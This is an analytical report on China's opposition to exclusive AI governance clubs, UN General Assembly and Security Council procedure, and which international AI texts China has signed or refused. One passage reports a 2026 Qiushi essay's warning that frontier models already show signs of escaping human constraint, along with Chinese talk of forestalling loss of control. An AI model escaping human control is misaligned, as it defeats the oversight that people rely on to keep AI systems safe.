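# China's opposition to exclusive AI governance clubs and how it would treat each club-made text at the United Nations

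## How a rule written by a few countries becomes a rule for all

The Chinese government wants states to write the international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations, where every country has a seat. It objects to rules that a few countries write among themselves and then offer to everyone else, and its standard phrase for such groupings is "small circles" (小圈子). But much of the detailed work on rules for advanced AI has come from clubs of this kind, in which states or companies write rules among themselves and decide who may join.

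A club's text gains universal status when the UN membership endorses it or when its sponsors turn it into a text addressed to all states. China could support this, tolerate it or try to stop it. Its choice would depend on the text's content and on the route the text takes, because one unwilling state has a great deal of power on some routes and very little on others.

### Four texts from four clubs

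The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the G7 code) in October 2023. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that build the most advanced AI, including testing models before release, publicly reporting their limits and protecting them against theft.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each company promised to define the level of risk it considers intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to deploy a model that it could not keep below that level. These promises are voluntary too. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, is among the signatories listed in *Frontier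 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of them in November 2024, and China is not a member. The network works on shared testing methods, which create no legal duties. It has since dropped "safety" from its name. A UK government press release of December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, introduced it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

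Pax Silica is a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. It had seven founding signatories and 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The declaration does not bind the member governments, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats it mainly as a signal to the rest of the world. The legally binding rules are the export controls that the United States and some of its partners apply under their own laws.

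None of the four texts binds a state, and the first two are not addressed to states. A UN resolution in favour of the G7 code would only add a recommendation to voluntary guidance, so the code would still not be legally binding, but it would have the backing of the UN as well as the G7.

### Through the General Assembly

The General Assembly is the most likely route for a rule written by a few countries to become a rule for all. Each of the 193 member states has one vote there and, as the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) points out, none has a veto.

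Only member states and the General Assembly's president can submit a draft resolution, so a company or a network of institutes would need a state to act for it. The sponsor normally negotiates with other delegations before it "tables" the draft, which means formally filing it under an item on the Assembly's agenda. The UN Secretariat translates the draft into the six official languages and circulates it to every member as an "L-document". Other states can co-sponsor the draft until it is adopted. Many drafts, including recent ones on AI, go through one of the Assembly's six Main Committees before the full Assembly (the plenary) considers them.

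Changes that sponsors make to their own draft are revisions. Any other state can propose an amendment, which the whole body then decides on. An unfriendly amendment also stops the sponsors from withdrawing the draft. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure, explains that a sponsor may withdraw its draft only as long as no other state has proposed an amendment. A state can also move to adjourn the debate on a draft, and if a simple majority agrees, the draft is dropped without a vote on its substance. Diplomats call this a no-action motion, a term explained in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook on the Assembly.

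If nobody asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts the draft by consensus. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* reports that roughly 80 percent of Assembly resolutions pass this way. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a delegation can dislike several paragraphs, let the text through, and then explain its reservations. But a single request for a vote ends consensus. In a recorded vote, the Secretariat notes how each state voted. Not counting abstentions, most questions need a simple majority, while those on peace and security, budgets and the admission of members need two thirds.

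These rules give an objecting state limited bargaining power. Sponsors want consensus and will make concessions to get it, but if the objector asks for too much, the sponsors can call a vote, win it, and restore the wording they had been ready to give up. China can therefore win changes to an Assembly resolution but cannot stop one alone.

A vote in November 2026 had most of these features. Russia had introduced a draft on AI governance in the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The United States, Britain and the European Union objected. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, so about two fifths of the UN's members were enough to carry it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gave 47 abstentions and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gave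 42, but the difference does not affect the result. EconoTimes did not report how China voted. The British delegate said the text plainly lacked consensus, but the committee took recorded votes on twelve of the thirteen texts it approved that day. The plenary was due to consider the draft in December.

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can discuss issues and make recommendations, but even a unanimous resolution does not bind states. Sponsors care so much about consensus because a state that voted against a recommendation has little reason to carry it out.

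### The Security Council, treaties and technical bodies

The Security Council can bind every member state. A resolution there needs nine votes out of fifteen, and under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States). China can therefore block a resolution by voting against it, except on procedural questions, but an abstention does not count as a veto. In May 2015 the Council adopted a resolution on small arms with exactly nine votes while China and five others abstained, as *Resolution passed by minimum number of affirmative votes* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) records. Since 2022 the General Assembly has been able to meet and examine each veto, as *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (Global Issues, 2024) describes. That may embarrass the state that cast the veto but does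 not overturn it. The Council deals with threats to peace, so a code of conduct for software companies would be an unusual subject for it.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so China can stay out of one however other states vote. International tax shows how a subject can move from a club to the UN by treaty. Rules on taxing multinational companies had come largely from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2023 the Second Committee approved a text under which tax cooperation should be "universal in approach and scope", in the words of the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation*. A year later Nigeria introduced a further text for the African Group, and 125 states voted for it, as the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* reported.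 That vote opened the way to talks on a UN tax convention. The African states had the UN start its own text instead of asking it to approve the OECD's rules.

A club's rules can also spread less visibly, through UN agencies and standards bodies. The members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a framework on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Better World Campaign describes the US-led Assembly resolution on AI of 2024 as based on that framework, though the campaign promotes the UN to Americans and may overstate the link. Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, which is a UN agency, and the International Organization for Standardization, which is not. Companies are free to ignore these standards until a law or contract refers to them, which happens often, and World Trade Organization rules tell members to base their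 technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. One of the eleven actions in the G7 code is to help develop such standards. Standards bodies look like the most natural route for the institutes' testing methods, because Chinese experts already sit on them and governments can agree on how to measure something without endorsing a club.

The UN also has two AI bodies, both limited to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

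Neither body can make rules, but the resolution that created both, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives clubs one opening. It requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The talks would be a reasonable place to start for a club that wanted some of its language in a UN document without a fight over a resolution.

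### Welcoming, endorsing and rewriting

If Japan proposed a resolution on the G7 code, much would depend on the verb it used. The weakest choice is "takes note of", which the UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) defines as expressing neither approval nor disapproval. In ordinary diplomatic usage, welcoming a text means approving of its existence and general direction, while endorsing it means putting one's own authority behind its contents. G7 leaders welcomed the code in October 2023 (G7, 2023), and their digital ministers endorsed the wider package containing it that December. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, helps establish this sequence.

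To rewrite the club's text, delegations drop its title and authorship and use its substance to negotiate a new UN document line by line, with every member entitled to take part.

China could well respond differently to a UN text that endorses the G7 code, one that welcomes it, and one that rewrites it. Endorsing the code would mean approving a document that China had no part in writing, including its warning against AI that undermines "democratic values". Welcoming it would commit China to less but would still credit the G7. A rewritten text could keep most of the safety measures without crediting any group. China might therefore accept demanding rules in a new UN text more readily than a sentence welcoming the G7 code, though this is an inference and no Chinese official has said so. In a rewrite, the sponsors would lose control of the wording and might lose the parts they care about most.

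### The scale of responses

Beijing's possible answers run from active support to outright refusal.

| Response | What the Chinese delegation does | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsor | Signs on as a supporter before adoption | It passes or fails with China's name on it |
| Join consensus | Lets the text through without a vote, perhaps with a statement of reservations | It passes as the work of the whole membership |
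| Join after amendment | Holds back until the wording changes, then lets the text through | It passes in altered form |
| Abstain or dissociate | Abstains in a vote or, where there is none, disowns some or all paragraphs | It can pass, without China's backing |
| Vote against or veto | Votes no | In the Assembly it can still pass; in the Security Council it fails |

Dissociation is the least familiar of these. Argentina gave a sweeping example in the Second Committee during the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate dissociated Argentina from every paragraph that did not fit its foreign policy and promised to send the list later. The texts stood, but Argentina had put on record that it would not regard itself as committed to those parts. With a treaty, a state can avoid commitment more thoroughly by refusing to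 ratify.

### Why Beijing's answer counts

The G7 code and the Seoul commitments are meant for the developers of the most capable models, and several of the leading developers are Chinese. If every state except China accepted such a rule, it would still not cover some of the companies it was meant for, and their competitors in other countries would have an excuse to ignore it. In the Security Council, China could block the rule with its veto.

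China has one vote in the General Assembly, and its influence there comes from working with the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that now has more than 77 members and makes up a majority of the Assembly. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Uruguay spoke for "the Group of 77 and China". In that statement, the Group of 77 (2026) called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI and argued that governance could not succeed if only the technologically strongest shaped it. It also asked for "policy space", meaning room for each country to set its own rules. These positions are consistent with China's own.

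The number of votes that agreement would bring is harder to estimate. The group's joint statements do not bind its members' votes, and many members have their own reasons to want computing power, money and training from whoever offers them. In November 2026, Paraguay voted with the West on the Russian draft, and Zambia abstained, saying that poorer countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

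## What Beijing objects to and what it asks for instead

President Xi Jinping announced China's principles for AI governance in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The English text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang called the timing striking because Britain's AI Safety Summit was two weeks away and the G7 was still working on its AI code.

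Much of the Initiative would be uncontroversial among G7 governments. China wants AI to stay under human control, warns against bias in training data and asks governments to stop terrorists from misusing the technology. The disagreement is over who writes the rules and who gets the technology. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also rejects the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, which Huang reads as a complaint about American restrictions on chips.

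### Does China object to every club?

Taken literally, the sentence opposing exclusive groups applies only to those that exist to hold other countries back. That would include a coalition to keep advanced chips out of China, but the G7 code is a poor fit because its eleven actions concern how developers test and protect their own models.

Elsewhere in the Initiative, China asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries", wide participation and a stronger voice for developing countries. A code that seven governments wrote for the world's developers falls short of these requests even if it obstructs nobody. So the purpose clause narrows that one sentence but narrows China's overall position only slightly.

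Chinese diplomats have made the objection in both forms. The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), the official record of the Council's first meeting on AI, includes a speech by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN. He accused certain developed countries of building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. A few sentences later he opposed "various forms of exclusive clubs" without attributing any purpose to them.

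His successor, Fu Cong, was more exact. At a later UN Security Council meeting, recorded in *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), he opposed "imposing on others rules formulated by a small number of countries" and, separately, "small cliques that target certain countries". Neither objection covers a group that writes rules for its own members and targets nobody. In the same speech, Fu reported with approval that the Chinese and American presidents, meeting in Lima, had affirmed that humans must control nuclear weapons, an understanding the two governments reached on their own. China also leads several smaller groups.

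Beijing seems to object more to clubs exporting their rules than to the clubs themselves. This is a problem for anyone who wants a club's text to gain universal status. The G7 can apply its code at home without doing anything Fu objected to, but his objection applies once it offers the code to everyone else. Fu's wording also suggests that Beijing would accept a rewritten text more readily than it would endorse the original.

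### What China asked for in 2023

China's requests on safety were already close to what several clubs have worked on. It proposed "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for riskier systems, and wanted developers to build AI that others can review, monitor and trace. Huang noted that this closely resembled American, British and European proposals, and thought that shared security risks offered the best opening for cooperation. China also invited companies and research institutes to take part, so it does not object to industry involvement in itself.

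The Initiative is more cautious about institutions. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This commits China to discussing an institution but does not indicate what powers it should have. The Initiative calls for decision-making that is gradual, based on consensus and fully respectful of "differences in policies and practices among countries".

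Deciding by consensus suits China because it lets any member hold up a decision. Equal rules for all also conflict somewhat with full respect for national differences. The easiest way to have both is to keep the common rules loose and let each government fill in the details, and China's later statements tend to favor this approach.

### "Small circles" in technology and trade

The wording is older than the Initiative. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, trace it to a Chinese position paper on AI ethics from November 2022, which opposed "exclusive blocs that maliciously obstruct the technological development of other countries". Huang adds that the position paper also called for regulation suited to "national conditions", and that Zhang repeated both points at the Security Council eight months later.

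Differing English translations can hide how consistent the Chinese phrase is. The UN's record of Zhang's speech has "exclusive small clubs", while China Daily, a state newspaper, has "exclusive small circles". In China Daily's version he also accuses "a certain developed country", where the UN's translators used the plural. The "small cliques" in Fu's 2024 speech are also "small circles" in a translation by two researchers at the University of Lodz.

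China also uses the phrase "small circles" when discussing trade. Asked in February 2026 about an American alliance on critical minerals, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China opposed any country disrupting the trading order through the rules of "small circles", as Xinhua's *'Small circles' disrupting global economic, trade order, says China* (2026) reported. A Chinese complaint about small circles in a speech on AI may likewise be about hardware supplies rather than the testing of AI models, so it is not necessarily a rejection of the G7 code or of the safety institutes.

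Fu's speech to the Security Council in September 2026 shows the difficulty. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI that is positive, good and beneficial to humanity* (2026, in Chinese), he criticised both exclusive small circles in science and technology and pressure on countries to take sides. He said such groups slow technical progress, harm smaller countries in particular, and split technical standards until systems no longer work together. The last objection could apply to competing safety tests as well as to chips. But Fu named no text or group, and his main point was that countries should be free to choose their own AI suppliers.

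### How the position moved between 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, China published a longer programme at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has thirteen points and does not mention small circles or exclusive groups. The plan lists things to build, including data centres, open-source communities and shared datasets. On safety, it proposes timely risk assessment, a testing system and sharing information about threats.

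China also encouraged the leading AI countries to set up "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would presumably let one country accept another's test results. It listed this under help for developing countries and gave no details. Mutual recognition requires testers to agree on methods, so China was asking for something close to what the safety institutes' network does.

Two months later Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, spoke in New York at the launch of the Global Dialogue. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, offered five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real actions. Xi had announced a broader initiative on global governance shortly before, and the principles apply it to AI. On sovereign equality, Ma wanted all countries to share in decisions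 as well as benefits, and said that AI governance must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". On the rule of law, he warned against stretching national security too far, which is China's usual complaint about technology restrictions.

By July 2026 Chinese diplomats were using a new term, "digital sovereignty", for the complaint about access. At the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide defined it as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Later that month China put the idea to a new UN forum on cyber security. The ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents it as a successor to "cyber sovereignty", an older Chinese principle. The 2023 complaint was that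 others were stopping countries from developing AI. The new claim is about the right to choose a supplier, which suits China now that it has AI products to sell.

Between those two events, Xi spoke in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he made four observations, on open innovation, security, respect for different civilisations and global governance. He did not mention small circles, but he opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places and promised thirty of them access to a Chinese weather-warning system.

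Xi went further on safety than before, calling for early-warning and emergency-response systems and for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists on Chinese technology, Rebecca Arcesati called this his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, but she doubted that Chinese leaders meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu linked the change to the progress of Chinese models, since a country near the frontier has more reason to worry about what advanced models do and more to gain from looking responsible.

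*How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), published four months later in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, contains both the sharpest attack on clubs and the gravest warning about AI. It accuses "individual countries" of imposing round after round of export controls, bypassing the UN to form "club-style small circles", and exporting a single standard of values while ignoring the core demands of the Global South. It also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint and that AI could threaten human survival.

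These two positions are hard to combine, because a danger of that size seems to call for cooperation with whoever has the best tests. Qing Yuan wants countries to make their regulations and ethical standards interoperable (able to work together), and complains that countries have no basis for recognizing each other's audit standards and risk categories. But the essay rejects a single regulatory template, and it recommends starting with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Tests for models that might escape control would come later, once countries had built some trust.

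An essay in Qiushi is a guide to Party thinking, not an instruction to negotiators, and it criticizes clubs in only a few lines of a long text. But it connects small circles to rule-making more plainly than most of the diplomats' speeches do. It also objects to clubs bypassing the UN. That objection would no longer apply to a club that brought its text to the UN for open negotiation, though the objection to exporting values might still apply.

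China's basic demands hardly changed over these three years. It still wants a central role for the UN, more influence for developing countries, national freedom to regulate and an end to technology barriers. But it now wants a framework sooner. In 2023 China wanted a "gradual approach" and in 2025 Ma still spoke of "gradually building" a framework, but Xi wanted one "at an early date", and Fu and Qiushi have since repeated the phrase. China also now has its own institution. In 2023 it wanted to discuss a body within the UN framework, but WAICO, the organisation it launched in Shanghai during the 2026 conference, has its own founding convention.

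### What "UN-centred" means in practice

Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and they have worked there mostly through the General Assembly. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities. The United States supported it, Fortune (2024) reported, a little over three months after the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI. China has also backed the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue.

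China looks to standards bodies for technical matters. Its Action Plan names the International Telecommunication Union, which is a UN agency, and the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which are not. China's UN-centred approach evidently does not require sending every question to a UN organ.

China's view of the Security Council is less settled. Zhang told the Council in 2023 that it could study the effects of AI in conflicts, and recalled that China had organised an informal Council meeting on emerging technologies in 2021. In September 2025 Ma went further and called the Council's role in advancing AI governance "indispensable", according to the automatic transcript in the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs,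 *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), describes the Council more mildly as "duty-bound to assist". The transcript is not an official record, so "indispensable" deserves little weight.

Both versions give the Council more to do than Russia would. Russia's ambassador said in 2024 that the Council was not the right platform for AI, and in 2025 his delegation could not see how the general subject fitted the Council's mandate. Brazil had argued in 2023 for the General Assembly instead. Ma suggested two narrow jobs for the Council: finding uses for AI in peacekeeping and organising a response to terrorists and criminals who misuse it. He did not ask the Council to regulate developers.

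France convened another Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, at which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke, according to Xinhua's *Security Council discusses AI development and responses to security risks* (2026). The French foreign minister, who chaired it, urged countries to write common rules within the UN framework. France, a G7 member, therefore agreed with China at least on the venue. In late November, Fu told a later Council debate that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology in general, as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported.

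China has a reason to keep the Council available because it has a veto there. It also has a reason to keep most AI questions out. The Council has only fifteen members, so critics could say that its rules let a few countries decide for everyone. Fu has said that "a handful of countries" should not determine how the world governs AI. No Chinese official seems to have applied this argument to the Council, so China's wish to keep most AI questions out is an inference, but it fits the narrow tasks that Ma proposed.

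China accepts work on AI governance outside the UN, provided it can present that work as supporting the UN. By 2026 its statements were less absolute than in 2024, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a UN meeting that the world had "only one system and one set of rules", with the UN at its core. In his speech celebrating the founding of WAICO, Xi asked countries to recognise the UN's "important role", a weaker phrase than the usual one. This probably did not signal a change of policy, because two weeks later Fu called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" and described WAICO as a complement to it (China Daily, 2026). But Qing Yuan credits the G20, the BRICS group and regional organisations with progress on AI, and admits that the UN framework struggles to coordinate all this work.

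### Five questions to put to a text

China has not published a test for which rules it can accept, but its recurring objections and requests suggest five questions that help predict how it would respond to a given text.

1. Did China help write the text, or can it reopen it? This follows from Fu's objection to rules that a few countries impose on others, and from Ma's demand that all countries contribute to decisions. Officially the complaint concerns every excluded country. China's own part in the drafting is the practical test, because its delegation decides how to respond. Sponsors can repair the fault by letting the Assembly negotiate the substance afresh.

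2. Does it require particular political values? Wang warned in 2024 against using one's own values as the only criterion, and Qiushi made the same charge against the clubs. The word "democracy" is not the obstacle, since China put democracy and freedom on its own list of humanity's common values in the Initiative. The difficulty comes when a group of states makes its own political system the standard for everyone. Amendments can usually remove such language.

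3. Does it restrict access to technology? China has raised this objection since at least 2022, first as a right to develop AI and later as a right to choose suppliers as well. Redrafting will not help much if the restriction is the purpose of the text.

4. Does it leave implementation to national law? Zhang wanted each country's rules to fit its own conditions, and Qiushi rejects a single template. A text that sets a goal and lets governments decide how to reach it would pass easily. One that sent foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories would not.

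5. Does it give developing countries a voice and practical help? China asks for both. A text that offered seats in a meeting but no training, funds or computing power would meet only half of the demand, and so would an aid programme that donors ran alone.

The question about access probably matters most. Zhang called the obstruction of other countries' technology malicious, a word neither he nor Fu applied to rules that merely came from a small group. China would probably vote against a text that restricted access, even one with generous promises to poorer countries. If a text's only problems were its authorship and a few phrases about values, China would have good reason to join after amendment. The fourth question is harder to weigh, because most AI texts are voluntary and already leave implementation to governments.

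### Principle, coalition or self-protection

China's stated objections may not be its real ones, and there are three common explanations for them. The first is that China means what it says and believes that all states should make the rules that apply to all. The second is that it wants the support of developing countries, and the third is that it wants to protect itself from outside constraint.

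The best evidence that China's position is principled is its consistency. Over three years, two ambassadors, a deputy foreign minister and the president have asked for much the same things before different audiences. China has also taken its own ideas to the UN General Assembly, where other countries could change or reject them, and has supported UN bodies that it does not control.

But China has given up very little for the principle so far. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. While that remains American policy, China can call for strong UN governance with little risk that the UN will soon govern Chinese companies.

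There is more evidence of coalition-building. In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a group at the UN for cooperation on AI capacity-building, and representatives of more than 80 countries came to its first meeting, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that Chinese scholars thought the West an unwilling partner and advised the government to turn to the Global South and pay attention to what countries there needed.

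Chinese diplomats' speeches at the UN also link AI to development far more often than to hegemony or the West. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) collected 794 documents containing their speeches from 2024 and 2025, tagged passages by theme and counted how often two themes appeared together. Of the 412 overlaps between AI and another theme, 40 percent were with development, 29 percent with governance and 13 percent with security. Only seven, under 2 percent, were with hegemony or the West, or eight if references to the United States are included.

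The figures show what China chooses to stress to an audience made up mostly of developing countries. The pattern is what one would expect if China were seeking their support, and it would have been different if its diplomats had mainly wanted to attack American policy. The figures cannot show whether China also believes what it says. They cover speeches only through the end of 2025, so they leave out the talk of digital sovereignty and the harsher tone of the Qiushi essay.

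Some developing countries have responded favourably. At Fu's briefing in July 2026, a Zambian diplomat called access to computing power the main constraint for most African countries and said the promises made in Shanghai were "of real consequence". Pakistan's ambassador welcomed WAICO. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer described WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI products and thought the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts. She wanted to see a broader range of countries join before she would believe it was working.

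China's wish to protect itself is clearest in the case of access to technology. Qiao-Franco and van Beek trace American chip restrictions back to 2015 and conclude that overcoming them, and the isolation they bring, became a practical aim of Chinese diplomacy. The Initiative's purpose clause makes most sense against that background.

China may also want to protect its domestic system from foreign rules, an argument based partly on what its diplomats leave out. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found nothing in the diplomats' speeches about surveillance at home or how anyone would enforce international rules. They also noted that the diplomats mostly left terms such as "fairness" and "inclusiveness" undefined, and concluded that China is deliberately vague to win broad support without accepting precise obligations.

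"Deliberately" is the authors' judgement, which their counts do not test. Any government also tends to use vague wording when it needs 193 states to agree. In texts outside the UN, China does address some difficult subjects. The Action Plan, for example, has a whole point on data, including cross-border flows and personal privacy. The missing enforcement is harder to explain away, as neither the Action Plan nor Xi's speech proposes a way to check whether states keep their promises.

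China regulates AI at home. Qiao-Franco and van Beek list Chinese rules that carry fines, including compulsory labels on deepfakes. But China resists other governments deciding what those rules should be. Self-protection therefore best explains the content of its objections, while the search for partners explains why it raises them at the UN and pairs them with offers of help. Principle may well play a part too, but no decision so far has required it.

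China's response to a UN text that included inspections, was drafted by all states and was popular with developing countries would show which of three motives matters most to it. A government acting on principle would accept the text, and one mainly concerned with avoiding outside constraint would try to remove the inspections. A government that cared most about its partners would find it very hard to vote no. The General Assembly's AI resolutions have not included inspections, so China has not yet had to choose.

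## The AI texts China has supported, signed and refused

China has been more willing to sign international AI texts than its speeches against exclusive "small circles" suggest. It supported seven of twelve prominent texts from 2019 to early 2026 and stayed out of the other five. None of the twelve is legally binding.

Five of them come from the AI summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023. Three come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began the same year.

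| Text and date | Who wrote it | China's part | What China did | What China said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | OECD governments; the G20 took the text over | Member of the G20, not of the OECD | Joined consensus | No separate explanation known |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | The Netherlands, with South Korea | Attended | Agreed to it | Recommended working through the UN |
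| Political Declaration on military AI, February 2023 | United States | None known | Stayed out | No reason known |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain, with its guests | Attended | Agreed to it | Ready to help build a governance framework |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States, with changes from others | Negotiated as a UN member | Co-sponsored | Called it complementary to China's own |
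| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Not among the leaders | Stayed out | No reason known |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain, with other ministers | Attended | Did not sign | No reason known |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China, with changes from others | Led the drafting | Sponsored | Most people in poorer countries lack real access to AI |
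| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with co-hosts | Attended | Did not endorse | Restated its own principles |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France, with India | Attended | Signed | Willing to cooperate and share achievements |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain, with earlier hosts | Attended | Did not endorse | Restated its own principles, including a UN role and broad consensus |
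| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | Took part | Endorsed | No separate explanation known |

### From the OECD to the G20

The OECD's recommendation on AI, adopted in May 2019, is the oldest and clearest case of China accepting a club's text. Its five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. China is not an OECD member and had no part in writing the principles.

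Japan chaired the G20 that year and put the principles to a wider group that included China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia. In June the G20's ministers attached them to their statement almost word for word, and the leaders welcomed them at Osaka. Both the ministers and the leaders acknowledged that the text came from the OECD.

The ministers "supported" the five principles but only "took note of" a second set of OECD recommendations on what policies governments should adopt. China therefore approved the general ideals but not the policy advice.

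The principles ask everyone who builds or runs AI to respect "democratic values", an ideal that conflicts with Beijing's later complaints. China did not block the phrase, so in the right setting a brief mention of values was not enough to make it refuse.

The G20 setting made the text much easier for China to accept. The G20 decides by consensus, so China could have delayed the text or bargained over it, even though others had written it. The principles were also so abstract that they required almost nothing. The trade war with the United States had begun, but the broad American controls on advanced chips and the Chinese position paper against exclusive blocs in AI were still three years away. Japan would find it harder to get China's agreement today.

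### Four AI summits

China joined 27 other countries and the EU at Bletchley Park two weeks after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China among the countries. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, told the meeting that Beijing was ready to do more to help build an international governance framework, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

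Britain chose who attended the Bletchley summit, so it was a club in the ordinary sense, but China was invited and attended, and the declaration included several things China had asked for. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility to test them. They also accepted that countries might classify risks differently according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they welcomed help for developing countries.

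Six months later, in Seoul, China signed neither of the two main texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. AI Seoul Summit (2024) lists the ten countries as the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, does not list China among the statement's signatories, but it records that Chinese officials attended in person and joined that day's discussions on safety.

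One explanation, from the Singapore-based researcher Kong Tuan Yuen in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), is that Beijing saw the Seoul framework as leaving out the views of China and of developing countries. This fits the leaders' declaration well. No developing country helped write it, and in the copy published by the UK government, the leaders promise to "protect and promote democratic values".

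It fits the ministers' statement much less well. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which promises help with skills and research and does not mention democratic values. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from its signatories, and Ireland belongs to the EU, which signed.

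The ministers asked for more than Bletchley had. They accepted a role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of risky models built in their countries, and planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe before the next summit. They also meant to share tests through their AI safety institutes, and China had not yet named one. Beijing may have disliked any of this, or it may have disliked building on priorities that the leaders had discussed without it the day before. My best guess is the greater detail, but the evidence does not settle it. A Chinese company had signed the separate commitments for developers a day earlier.

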